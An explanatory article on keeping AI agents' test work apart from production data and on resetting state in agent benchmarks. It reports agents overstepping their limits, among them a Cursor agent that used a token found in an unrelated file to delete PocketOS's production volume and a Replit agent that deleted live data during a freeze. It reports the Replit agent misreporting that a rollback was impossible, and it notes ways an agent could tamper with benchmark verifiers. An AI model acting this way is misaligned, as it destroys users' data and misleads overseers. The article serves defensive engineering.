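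Webhooks are requests that one application automatically sends to another when something happens. An order placed in staging may trigger a webhook to the shop's warehouse, where staff pack and ship a parcel. An agent can also cut off notices that production needs. If both environments share an account with a payment company and the agent redirects payment notices to the staging site, the live shop stops receiving confirmation of which customers have paid.

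For the links that depend on credentials, the condition for separation can be written with sets. Let K be all the credentials an agent can use, including any it might find in files, and let W(k) be everything that credential k allows it to change. With these credentials, the agent can change anything in

W = ⋃ W(k), for all k in K

Staging is separate from production only if the agent can't change anything that belongs to production. Telling the agent to work only in staging doesn't reduce what it is able to change.

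### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent working in its staging environment deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events:

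1. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing custom web addresses.
4. It sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume that held production data.
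5. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups, which Railway stored in the same volume, went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newest rental companies were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

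Crane wrote this account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April, in which he wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. The article describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab also states that the customer has all its data back. He explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who haven't set up backups, and that the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

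Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token had far more rights than its job required. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes three types that users can create in the dashboard:

| Token | What it can reach | Recommended use |
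|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | One workspace | Automation shared by a team |
| Project | One environment in one project | Deployments, automation for one service |

The broadest token is thus the one Railway recommends for work on a developer's own machine, which is where the agent found Crane's.

A project token, which is limited to one environment, might not have saved the database either. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, Railway user 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can delete volumes, so the limit would have protected production only if the token was for staging. If the web addresses belonged to the production site, the token would have needed access to production. Crane's job called for a token that could only manage web addresses.

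It is also unclear why the agent's request contained the ID of a production volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment, but lists deletion only for the volume. The agent may have picked the wrong ID, or the two environments may have shared the volume.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This explanation is plausible but weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards from the text in its context, which by then included the outcome and an angry question. The request itself is better evidence. The agent also said it had broken a rule against destructive git commands, but the deletion didn't involve git, so the rule as written didn't cover it.

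This agent ran commands and called an infrastructure API instead of clicking through web pages. Railway's dashboard would have given a web agent some protection that the API did not. It asked users for confirmation when they deleted a project, and volumes deleted there could be recovered for 48 hours. But staging and production still would not have been separated. If a person is logged in to a hosting account, an agent in that browser can usually do whatever the person can in both environments. The dashboard also runs on the same API, so an agent that sends requests from a script might bypass the dashboard's checks.

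Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost data through the same API request. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that failed to start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer deleted one, which turned out to hold the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and the thread records no recovery.

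### One database for testing and live data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had spent nine days building an application with the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent worked directly on the application's only database, which served both development and live use, although Lemkin's team had assumed that each had its own.

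Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeated eleven times, in capital letters, that the agent was not to change anything. The agent could still change the database because it had write access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable" (SFist, 2025).

When asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback (returning the application to an earlier saved state) wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Like the PocketOS agent, this one explained itself, writing that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Its answer about the rollback was false, which is a good reason not to rely on this explanation either.

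Within days, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases. The agent can now change the development database but can only read production data, through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. Development changes can still affect production when the user publishes a new version, because Replit then applies changes in the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent removed the phone number column during development, publishing can delete customers' phone numbers from production. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval.

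Neither case shows how often agents cause this kind of damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, based on three reports. Such a list can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't count the agents that worked in staging without causing harm. It also misses losses that companies don't disclose. The accounts also come largely from people with an interest in them. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own tools for agents.

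### Keeping credentials apart

The strongest protection is to give staging its own hosting account, database login and keys for outside services, and to run the agent where it can't read production's credentials. A separate staging account alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the production token would still have been in a file on the same machine. An agent that needs only staging can run in a container or under a separate user account that can access only the staging files.

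For a web agent, the equivalent is its own account in the application and the hosting dashboard. On Railway, administrators can mark an environment as restricted. Other members can then see that it exists and deploy code to it, but can't view its settings or logs. An agent with an ordinary member's account therefore has much less access to a restricted production environment than one working in an administrator's browser, though it may still be able to deploy faulty code.

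Railway advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It also offers a connection designed for agents, which uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. In the notation above, this connection adds a narrow credential to K but doesn't remove the broad ones, so an agent that can also run commands may still find an old token in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

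### Synthetic data and stubs

Synthetic data is invented data with the same structure as the real records. If every customer in staging has an email address at a domain the company controls, a reminder sent by mistake goes to a test mailbox. Synthetic data must include the unusual cases that cause faults, such as very long names, missing postcodes and orders with a hundred items, or developers will be tempted to go back to real data.

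A stub is a stand-in for an outside service. It accepts the same requests as the real service and returns plausible replies, but doesn't send emails or move money. Suppose an agent has to test a refund of 30.00 in staging:

1. The agent presses "Refund" on the order page.
2. The application sends the request to the stub's address instead of the payment company's.
3. The stub records the order number and the amount, and replies that the refund succeeded.
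4. The page displays the confirmation.
5. The test checks that the stub received exactly one request, for 30.00.

If the agent presses the button twice, the stub records two requests and no customer receives extra money. Stubs for email and webhooks work the same way. Many payment companies also offer a test mode, which has its own keys and imitates their service more closely than a homemade stub does.

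A stub protects a real service only if the application can't still reach that service. If developers replace the payment service's address with a stub's but leave the live email key in place, a test refund moves no money but still sends the customer a confirmation. Developers can catch such omissions by blocking the staging server's connections to all outside addresses except those on a short list, because the email then fails instead of reaching the customer.

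### Delayed deletion and separate backups

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, so a volume deleted either way can be recovered for two days. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, and it doesn't cover every way of losing data. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a forum thread from May, distinguishes deleting a volume from wiping it and mentions the 48 hours only for deletion. An agent that deletes rows from the database without deleting the volume doesn't trigger the delay.

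Backups can restore such rows, unless the backups are deleted too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of backup for Postgres databases. Volume backups are copies made daily, weekly or monthly, and wiping the volume deletes them all. Point-in-time recovery can restore the database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks, which is useful when an agent has deleted some rows and someone knows when. A dump is a file containing the database's contents that the customer can store anywhere. According to the guide, only dumps kept off site survive the deletion of a volume or project.

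With a nightly dump, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most about a day of bookings, instead of three months, while it waited for Railway. The dumps also need a separate login, because Railway's account tokens cover everything the user can access there and could expose dumps stored in the same account. Storing them with another company, under credentials the agent can't read, avoids this.

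The following table compares how the safeguards would have affected the two cases involving agents:

| Safeguard | PocketOS | SaaStr |
|---|---|---|
| Production credentials out of the agent's reach | Prevents the deletion | Prevents it, if development has its own database |
| Token limited to staging | Prevents it, but can't manage production's web addresses | No effect while there is only one database |
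| Token limited to managing web addresses | Prevents it | Not relevant |
| Synthetic data and stubs | No effect | No effect unless development has its own database |
| 48-hour delay on deleting a volume | Allows recovery within two days | Little help if the agent deletes records inside the database |
| Backups stored apart from the data | Limit the loss to the time since the last backup | Allow recovery even if the rollback fails |

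The guide also recommends practising a restore before an emergency. The developer loads a dump into an empty database, compares each table's row count with production, and notes how long the restore took and how old the dump was. These two figures show how long the application would be down and how much recent data it would lose. The practice database should be separate from production, because loading an old dump into production could overwrite the data the backup is meant to protect.

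## Does a fresh browser session isolate a run?

Separate credentials keep an agent in staging out of production, but agents that share a staging environment can still change each other's starting conditions. Many developers therefore open a new browser session for each run. This clears whatever earlier runs left in the browser, but it doesn't reset the server.

### What a new context separates

Playwright is a Microsoft software library that lets programs control browsers, and several web agents use it. Playwright's *Isolation* compares browser contexts to incognito profiles. Each context has its own cookies, localStorage and sessionStorage, and one browser can hold many contexts because they take little time and few resources to create. An ordinary context writes no browsing data to disk, according to Playwright's documentation, so its contents disappear when it closes. Opening a new tab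 for each run doesn't fully isolate the runs, since tabs in one context share most of this storage.

Playwright recommends starting with a new context over cleaning up an old one. Developers easily forget a cleanup step, and cleanup cannot remove some traces, such as the browser's record of visited links. Ukani and colleagues used that record to find out which browser agents reuse a profile. Their test page had the agent follow a link, then displayed the same link in a later session, where its colour showed whether the browser still had a record of the visit. An agent that works from screenshots could tell from link colours which search results an earlier run had opened.

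A new browser context leaves everything outside the browser unchanged, including the account, the database, server caches and outside services. An exception is an application that uses a cookie to keep each session's server data separate, as in the benchmark OSWorld 2.0. Contexts on one machine also usually share its network address, so a site that limits requests per address counts their requests together.

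### Two agents in one account

In an invented example, a shop keeps the cart in its database under the customer's account and the chosen sort order in localStorage. Agent A has to add a blue mug to the cart, and agent B has to buy a kettle. Each has its own context, but both use the same test account:

1. A sorts the products by price. The page stores `sort = "price"` in A's localStorage, and B's localStorage stays empty.
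2. A adds the mug, and the server writes a new line to the account's cart.
3. B adds the kettle and opens the cart, which now lists a kettle and a mug.
4. B presses "Check out" and pays for both.
5. A's verifier looks for the mug, finds an empty cart and marks the run as a failure.

B has bought a mug nobody asked it to buy, and A has failed a task it carried out correctly. The contexts worked as intended, since neither agent could read the other's browser storage.

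If both contexts start from one saved login, the agents may also share a session, because they usually send the same session cookie and the server treats them as one browser. If A logs out, B may lose its session during checkout. Logging in separately would give each agent its own session, but they would still share one cart.

Playwright's *Authentication* advises against a shared account when tests change server-side state. It recommends one account per worker. Workers are processes that run in parallel, each running its own tests one at a time. With this setup, agents A and B would have had separate carts if they had run in different workers. But all tests in one worker use the same account, so a mug that one test leaves in the cart is still there for the next. Even separate accounts share the rest of the shop. If only one mug is in stock, the first agent to buy it makes the second agent's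 task impossible.

### Saved login state

If each login takes 15 seconds, logging in again for each of 800 runs takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Playwright can instead save the cookies, localStorage and IndexedDB data of a logged-in context to a file and load them into each new context. It has no function for saving sessionStorage, so a site that keeps its login there needs an extra script. A newer version of Playwright's guide also lists passkeys, which replace passwords, as a form of login state.

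The file can hold much more than the login, because Playwright saves whatever the site has stored when the file is created. If a developer creates it after an agent has worked in the context, every later context that loads the file starts with the data that agent left behind. In the photo editor example, an entry that falsely marks the customer as paying would return in each supposedly fresh session. Playwright's sample code avoids this by opening an empty context, logging in and saving the state immediately.

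Anyone who has the saved session file may be able to impersonate the account, so Playwright warns developers not to store it with their code. An agent that can read the project's files can use it too, as the PocketOS agent used a token it found. When the session expires, the developer has to delete the file and log in again.

### Four set-ups compared

The table below compares four ways to give an agent a browser. In all four, the account and other server-side state carry over unless someone resets them separately.

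| Set-up | What carries over in the browser | Logins | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | The whole profile, including logins, history and open tabs | None where the user is already logged in | The agent sees what the user sees |
| Persistent agent profile | Everything earlier runs stored there | Once per site, until the session expires | Resembles a returning visitor, but with the agent's history |
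| New context for each run | Nothing, unless the developer loads saved state | Every run, or once with a saved login | Resembles a first-time visitor |
| New browser in a new container | As for a new context; downloaded files and local programs don't carry over either | As for a new context | Resembles a first-time visitor on a new machine |

A realistic browser state matters most when the agent is testing software. An agent that starts in a new context won't find a fault that appears only when the browser still holds data from an older version of the application. With a persistent profile it may find the fault, but the data in that profile could also come from an earlier agent's mistake.

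*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, found that the browsers it examined automatically sent the user's cookies with the agent's requests. It recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser, so they can't change the user's cookies, history or localStorage. The agent then can't use the user's existing logins, and logging in again is inconvenient for people who use agents in their daily browsing. The article is about attacks, but the same separation limits accidental changes.

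In a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Add persistent browser state/cookie configuration to built-in Playwright MCP server*, a user complained that Cursor's built-in browser tool started fresh each time, so the agent couldn't reach Google Docs, GitHub or internal company tools that required a login. One proposed remedy was to let the agent load the user's own Chrome profile, which would also expose that profile to the agent's mistakes.

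Starting a fresh session can itself cause writes. A site that finds no cookies usually shows its consent banner again, so the agent has to deal with it in every run. In tests by Ukani and colleagues, four of eight agents accepted all cookies on at least one of three versions of a page, although the page had an equally simple button for refusing them. Each new login also creates a session on the server and may trigger an email about an unknown device.

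A container isolates the browser's environment as well as its storage. Similarly, Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, says it runs each session in its own virtual machine, so sessions don't compete for memory and processing power. Customers can reuse a context in later sessions to stay logged in, but this also restores the stored data. A container isolates the application's database only if the application also runs inside the container.

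### Defaults of browser tools

Coding agents often control a browser through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a language model using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Playwright provides an MCP server and a separate command-line tool, and Google provides an MCP server for Chrome's developer tools. Their defaults differ:

| Tool | Default profile | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
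| Playwright MCP | Kept on disk, one for each project folder | `--isolated` starts each session fresh |
| Playwright's command-line tool | Kept in memory until the browser closes | `--persistent` keeps it on disk |
| Chrome DevTools MCP | Kept on disk, one for all instances of the server | `--isolated` uses a temporary profile |

By default, Playwright's command-line tool stores its browser profile temporarily, while its MCP server uses lasting storage, according to *Profile & State* and *Sessions & Dashboard*. A developer who switches from the command-line tool to the MCP server therefore moves to lasting storage without changing any setting. Even the temporary profile isn't new for each task, since two tasks in the same open browser share it.

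The third tool leaves `--isolated` off by default, according to Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site. Glama's *Chrome DevTools MCP*, a copy of Google's instructions in a directory of MCP servers, adds that the server doesn't clear its profile between runs and that all instances share it. Data from one project can therefore affect an unrelated one. Suppose a developer builds a shop and then a calendar, and both run at `http://localhost:3000`. They have the same origin, so an agent that tests the calendar finds the shop's entries in localStorage. If both applications use an entry called `user`, the calendar may read the shop's entry and fail to load. Playwright MCP keeps the two projects' data separate, but successive runs on the calendar still share a profile.

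Only one browser at a time can use a Playwright profile, and the MCP server fails to start if another browser has locked the profile. Two agents can work on one project in parallel only if they have separate profiles or use `--isolated`.

Both MCP servers can also connect to the browser the user already has open. Playwright's server does this through an extension. According to Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, Google's server requires Chrome 144 or later, and the user has to enable remote debugging and add the `--autoConnect` option. The guide advises using this mode only with trusted agents. After this setup, Chrome displays a dialog asking for permission to start a debugging session, as an example in Chrome for Developers' *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* shows. This permission is much broader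 than permission for a particular click.

Ukani and colleagues tested eight consumer agents in 2025 and found that four kept some state between sessions by default: Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director. Their test page tried to store a timestamp in a cookie, localStorage and IndexedDB, then checked for it in a new session, both immediately and an hour later. They included the delay because Project Mariner took time to save its state. ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies, so a login could survive but a cart in localStorage could not. Director neither told users that it kept state nor let them delete it.

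Claude for Chrome was not among the four, but it is an extension, so it presumably leaves its data in the user's own browser profile. The developers may have changed any of these defaults since the tests.

### Two overwritten tabs

An agent that works in the user's own browser can also damage unsaved work in other tabs. Achiya Cohen (כהן), who maintains a server that lets agents control Apple's Safari browser, Safari MCP, describes a case in *An AI agent overwrote two of my browser tabs*. An agent was testing a new feature in its own tab. When Cohen returned from dinner, two other tabs that had held unsaved work, in a messaging dashboard and a workflow tool, showed pages the agent had chosen.

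The server was supposed to apply the agent's commands only to the agent's tab. It looked for that tab in three steps:

1. If the current tab contains a marker that the server placed there, use it.
2. Otherwise, switch to the tab number saved earlier and check for the marker again.
3. If that fails, use the front tab of the front window.

The third step selects whatever tab the user has in front. The server could lose track of its own tab if, for example, a new page failed to load and the marker disappeared. The agent's next command to open a page would then replace the user's page. The fault was in the browser tool, which carried out the model's reasonable decision in the wrong tab.

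Cohen first changed the server to return an error instead of using the front tab, but this protection lasted only 30 seconds after the agent opened a tab. In longer sessions, a routine for recovering from closed tabs could erase the saved tab number, and the server would take over the user's tab again. The lasting fix was to record for the whole session that the agent had opened its own tab. If the server loses that tab, it now takes no action and returns an instruction to open a new one. An agent that has never opened a tab can still act on the front tab, because some tools need to read the page the user is viewing.

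Cohen missed the fault in testing because the test browser had only one window and no other work open, so the agent's tab and the user's tab were the same. A separate browser for the agent would not have fixed the tracking, but the front tab would have been the agent's. This account comes from the tool's developer, and no published data supports its estimate that the first fix worked in about 95% of real sessions.

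### Benchmarks that keep application state in the browser

Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, present a benchmark whose sites keep their main records in the browser instead of on a server. It has 112 tasks on copies of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. The copies store their changing data in localStorage, and the agent starts out logged in. The benchmark's software opens a dedicated browser for each task, and every site has four special addresses:

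| Address | Effect |
|---|---|
| `/config` | Sets up the task, including any artificial delays or errors |
| `/finish` | Displays the difference between the starting state and the current state |
| `/submit` | Captures the final localStorage and the agent's answer for scoring |
| `/clear` | Restores the site's default data |

For tasks that change data, the verifier compares localStorage before and after the run. Let s₀ be the starting state, s_T the final state, and a₁ to aₙ the task's assertions, each of which requires a particular value in the difference Δ(s₀, s_T). The reward is

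r = 1 if a₁, …, aₙ all hold for Δ(s₀, s_T), and r = 0 otherwise

A language model grades tasks that only ask for information, and tasks that combine both kinds have to pass both checks.

This design makes a full reset simple. A new browser context has an empty localStorage, so the site loads its default data and no booking from an earlier run remains. Two agents can work at the same time under the same user name without sharing a cart. Each copied site has its own origin, so opening `/clear` on the mail site doesn't reset the calendar.

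Clearing localStorage before the result is checked destroys the evidence of what the agent did. Suppose an agent books a flat on the Airbnb copy, then runs `localStorage.clear()` to remove a stuck dialog. This also deletes the booking, so the verifier finds no difference from the starting state and gives a reward of 0, even though the agent had met its goal. On a typical live booking site, the server would still have the booking. Test software can cause the same loss by closing the browser before copying the data, or by checking the result from a new browser context. REAL's software captures localStorage when the agent finishes.

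Clearing can also hide a mistake. If the agent books the wrong flat, opens `/clear` and books the right one, the final state is the same as if it had booked only the right one. On a live site, two hosts would have received a booking. An agent that can run scripts in the page could also write the expected booking into localStorage without using the site's booking form.

The verifier could check the frame condition more easily than in most applications, because each site keeps all the relevant data in one store. But the assertions, as Garg and colleagues describe them, test only for expected changes. In an example from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses some of REAL's tasks, the checker requires that the order include a pizza and total less than $30. If the checker has no other conditions, it would pass a $28 order that included a pizza and an unrequested dessert.

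Kara and colleagues scored all 112 tasks with REAL's language model evaluator because they considered it more accurate than the localStorage check. The evaluator may be better at recognising a correct booking in an unexpected format, but results for model judges in other benchmarks suggest that it would also miss many extra changes.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates the REAL benchmark as a fully self-contained sandbox. WorkArena doesn't qualify because it depends on remote ServiceNow systems that evaluators can't reliably reset or copy. REAL still needs a server to deliver its pages, though, and *PersonaCUABench* had to drop three tasks because the host of the Amazon copy was unreachable from the researchers' network.

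Keeping all the data in one browser also means that users can't affect each other. An email sent on the Gmail copy reaches nobody, and the two agents from the cart example would each see only their own purchases. To measure how an agent's writes affect other people, evaluators need an application with shared data on a server and a way to reset that data.

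## How can server-side state be separated and reset?

Opening a new browser context doesn't reset the server's data, so evaluators need another way to restore databases, sessions, caches and queues. The simplest is to give each run its own copy of the whole application. Full copies take time, memory and disk space, so newer systems copy only what a run changes, or let many runs share one server while keeping their data separate. Evaluators can't do any of this with an application that somebody else hosts.

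### Docker containers in WebArena

Zhou and colleagues released WebArena's sites as Docker images in 2023, with scripts that return them to a fixed starting state. An image is a read-only package of a program, its settings and its starting data. Docker starts a container from the image and keeps the container's changes in a separate writable layer. To reset a site, an operator typically deletes the container, which discards this layer, and starts a new one from the same image.

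Replacing the container also removes changes that nobody noticed, because it discards every order, forum post and edited price inside, whereas a cleanup script deletes only the records it was written to delete. Docker volumes store files outside the container and survive its deletion, so a shop that keeps its product photos in a volume may start the next run with photos from the last one. The agent's browser also keeps its data. If the shop's login sessions were stored in the old container, the browser sends a cookie that the new container doesn't recognise, and the agent is logged out. Evaluators therefore have to reset the browser and the server together.

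The main drawback is the storage and time needed to start the new container. *WEBSERV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that launching WebArena's shop takes about 6 GB of storage and about a minute, although it took only 9 seconds in the paper's own test on a large server. Launching a new shop before each of WebArena's 812 tasks would add 13.5 hours to an evaluation at one minute per launch, or 2 hours at 9 seconds.

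### Ordering tasks on a shared copy

Evaluators can save time by running several tasks on the same copy of a web application before resetting it, but changes made during one task may then affect later ones. BrowserGym reduces this risk for WebArena by running dependent tasks in a suitable order.

One of WebArena's example tasks is to delete the reviews written by a scammer called Yoke. Suppose another task asks how many reviews a lamp has, and Yoke wrote one of them. If the deletion comes first, the count will be one lower than the verifier's expected answer. The two tasks can use the same copy of the shop if the counting task comes first.

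To state this rule with sets, let W(t) be the data that task t changes and R(t) the data that can affect its result. Task a can run before task b without a reset if

W(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅

The counting task changes nothing, so it can run before any other task. The deletion task changes the reviews, which are in R(b) for the counting task, so the deletion has to run after the count.

This ordering is based on the changes the tasks are meant to make. If an agent deletes the wrong reviews, W(a) is larger than the evaluator assumed, and the order may no longer be safe. Ordering also doesn't help with repeated attempts at one task, because Yoke's reviews are gone after the first success. If two tasks each change data the other needs, the evaluator has to reset the site between them.

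Running tasks in a fixed order is also slow. Ten five-minute tasks run one after another take 50 minutes, however many machines are available. Running them all at once on a single server would be faster, but the agents could then change each other's data. Lu and colleagues criticise an earlier training method, WebAgent-R1, for letting several agents share a server this way, which they warn can make training unstable.

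### Copying only the changed blocks

When a program first changes a file from the image, Docker copies the entire file into the container's writable layer. A shop's database files may be several gigabytes each, so changing one customer's phone number can make Docker copy gigabytes of data.

Lu and colleagues' WebServ runs the same sites in Incus, another kind of container software. Incus can use copy-on-write file systems, which divide files into small blocks and copy a block only when a program changes it. If a program in a new container changes a phone number that lies in one 128 KB block, the container stores its own copy of that block and shares the rest with the original.

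Lu and colleagues compared the two methods by launching WebArena's shop on a machine with 1,024 GiB of memory:

| Per container | WebServ | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | 1.78 s | 8.96 s |
| Storage | 28 MiB | 6.78 GiB |
| Memory | 1.74 GiB | 1.63 GiB |

WebServ launched the shop about five times faster and used about 240 times less storage. The paper calls the start-up "sub-second", but its own measurement was 1.78 seconds. Memory use didn't fall, because each container still runs its own web server and database server.

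The researchers ran more than 200 containers on one machine. Based on the figures in the table, 200 shops would need about 5.5 GiB of storage with WebServ and more than 1.3 TiB with Docker. The paper claims that WebServ can scale to thousands of parallel runs on a single machine, but each shop uses 1.74 GiB of memory, so the test machine would run out of memory before it reached 600 shops.

WebServ can also copy a running container, so an evaluator can save the shop after an agent has filled its cart and start several checkout attempts from that point. Lu and colleagues used the system to train agents by reinforcement learning, with up to 512 environments at once on four machines. They tested only the WebArena sites where tasks change data, and left out the map and the copy of Wikipedia because agents only read them. Agents can usually share one copy of a read-only site, provided that reading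 leaves no trace that a later agent can see, such as a list of recent searches.

### One replaceable state for each run

Developers who build websites for evaluation can store each run's data in a form that is easy to replace. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from an email account and a bank. The benchmark includes 31 self-hosted websites, many of which imitate services such as Gmail and Slack.

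The framework for these sites stores each identity's data in a state envelope, a JSON document that contains the task's data and some information about it. The site reads a browser cookie named `user_id` to find the right envelope, so two agents with different cookies can use one mail site at the same time and see different inboxes. An agent's uploaded files belong to the same identity, and a reset can remove them together with the envelope. The setup program writes the starting JSON to the site before a run, and the evaluator reads the final JSON and the uploaded files afterwards.

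Separation thus depends on the cookie. If two runs receive the same value by mistake, they share all their server-side state. If an agent deletes all its cookies to get rid of a stuck dialog, the site can no longer match the agent to its stored state, and the agent's work may seem to have vanished although the server still has it. Each site has its own host name instead of its own port on a shared host, so the browser doesn't send the mail site's cookie to the bank.

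Task authors can inspect, edit and reset a site's state on a special page. If an agent could open such a page, it could tamper with its own result, as is possible on REAL's sites. BreakingWeb, the benchmark in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, protects its reset function with a secret that only the test software has.

BreakingWeb serves copies of seven kinds of website from a single process. Each run gets its own session, which the software creates from the task's name and an integer seed. The software builds a fresh state object and saves an immutable snapshot of it. All random choices in the starting data depend on the seed, so the same task and seed always produce byte-identical data.

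After the run, the evaluator compares the snapshot with the final state to find side effects. For example, when the task is to add the cheapest cable to a shopping cart, the evaluator requires one new cart item and penalises changes to other cart items, addresses, payment methods, orders and returns.

BreakingWeb's main comparison requires both runs of a task to start from the same state. The benchmark runs each of its 519 tasks once on a normal site and once with a planted difficulty, such as a server error, for 1,038 runs per model. The difference between the two scores is meant to measure the effect of that difficulty. If the second run started with an order left over from the first, the difference would also include the effect of the order.

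Both frameworks work because their developers gathered each run's data in one place. An ordinary online shop spreads its data across a database, a session store, a search index, a cache and a queue, and its developers never planned to replace them all together.

### Database branches in a shared server

*CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separates runs on existing software while starting the web server and database server only once. Each run, called an environment, receives a state capsule containing its own changeable data.

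For the database, the capsule contains a branch, a record of how this environment's data differs from a shared starting version. If b is the shared version and δᵢ the changes made in environment i, the agent in that environment sees

Vᵢ = b ⊕ δᵢ

where ⊕ means that the private changes take precedence over the shared data. For example, b may contain 100,000 products and an empty cart. If agent A adds a blue mug, δ_A contains one new cart row. Agent B has no private changes yet, so it still sees the empty cart. Nobody writes to b.

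Other data needs different treatment. Users' files also become private changes to a shared base. Caches and search indexes get a separate area for each environment, and the system may rebuild them if that is cheaper than copying. It creates temporary connections anew. For any two environments i and j, the data they can write, Wᵢ and Wⱼ, must not overlap:

Wᵢ ∩ Wⱼ = ∅

To meet this condition, someone has to list all the data that a group of tasks can change. If the system can't reliably separate an item on the list, it gives each environment a private copy of the service that holds that item. Items missing from the list don't get this protection.

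The paper illustrates the design with a shopping cart. Each version of an environment's data has a number, called its generation. If A starts in generation 4, the example works as follows:

1. A presses "Add to cart". Before the server handles the request, the system looks up A's current generation and selects the matching database branch, session and cache area.
2. The server writes the product to A's branch. A sees it in the cart, while B's cart stays empty.
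3. The evaluator inspects A's cart through the same generation, so it can't read B's data by mistake.
4. To reset A, the system stops accepting new requests from A and lets those already in progress finish, together with any background work they started. This is called draining.
5. The system prepares generation 5, with a clean branch, a new session and an empty cache area. Generation 4 remains the official version in case the preparation fails.
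6. When every part is ready, the system switches A to generation 5 in a single step and rejects any late request that still belongs to generation 4. A can now start again with an empty cart.

B can keep working throughout, because the reset doesn't touch its branch and the shared web server never restarts.

### Caches and background jobs

Two runs with separate database branches can still affect each other through a shared cache. Suppose the shop caches each customer's cart under the name `cart:customer7`, and A and B both use customer 7's account. A adds the mug and opens the cart, which stores a cached copy. When B opens its own cart, the server displays that copy, including the mug. B's database branch is still correct, but B may now remove the mug or pay for it. Each cached entry therefore needs to carry the same identity as the database request that produced it, as in `env-A:gen-4:cart:customer7`.

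The generation number in this name prevents a similar error after a reset. Without it, A would start its next run with a clean database but might still see the old mug from the cache. Search indexes can cause the same problem, for instance by still returning a deleted product.

Background jobs need an identity because they often run in a separate process. When A places an order, the web server may add a job to a queue that reduces the stock by one. If the job contains only the product number, the worker process cannot determine which branch to change, and could reduce B's stock or write to the shared version. Attaching A's identity to the job lets the worker change the right branch. If the job is still waiting when A switches to generation 5, the system can use the job's old generation number to avoid applying it to the new data.

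Web servers often keep database connections open and reuse them to save time. If a connection last used for agent A still points to A's branch of the database, agent B's next request may read or change A's cart. To prevent this, the system has to set the connection's identity again for each request or keep a separate connection for each agent.

Yan and colleagues tested the switch between generations in 100 stress trials. With draining and a single-step switch, no request was served a mixture of old and new data, and the system rejected all 100 requests sent while A's route was closed. Switching directly, without these precautions, produced mixtures in every trial.

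### Measured costs of sharing a server

The following table gives the results for WebArena's sites when several environments started together:

| Environments at once | Preparation, Docker | Preparation, CUA-Sandbox | Memory per environment, Docker | Memory per environment, CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.6 s | 20.4 s | 2,112 MiB | 493 MiB |
| 8 | 68.9 s | 25.7 s | 2,103 MiB | 464 MiB |
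| 16 | 120.8 s | 44.2 s | 2,083 MiB | 436 MiB |

Storage per environment fell from about 6.6 GiB to 13 MiB. Most of that reduction comes from copy-on-write, which WebServ also uses. Creating a branch of a 3.6 GB shop database took 0.054 seconds with copy-on-write and 4.8 seconds with a full copy.

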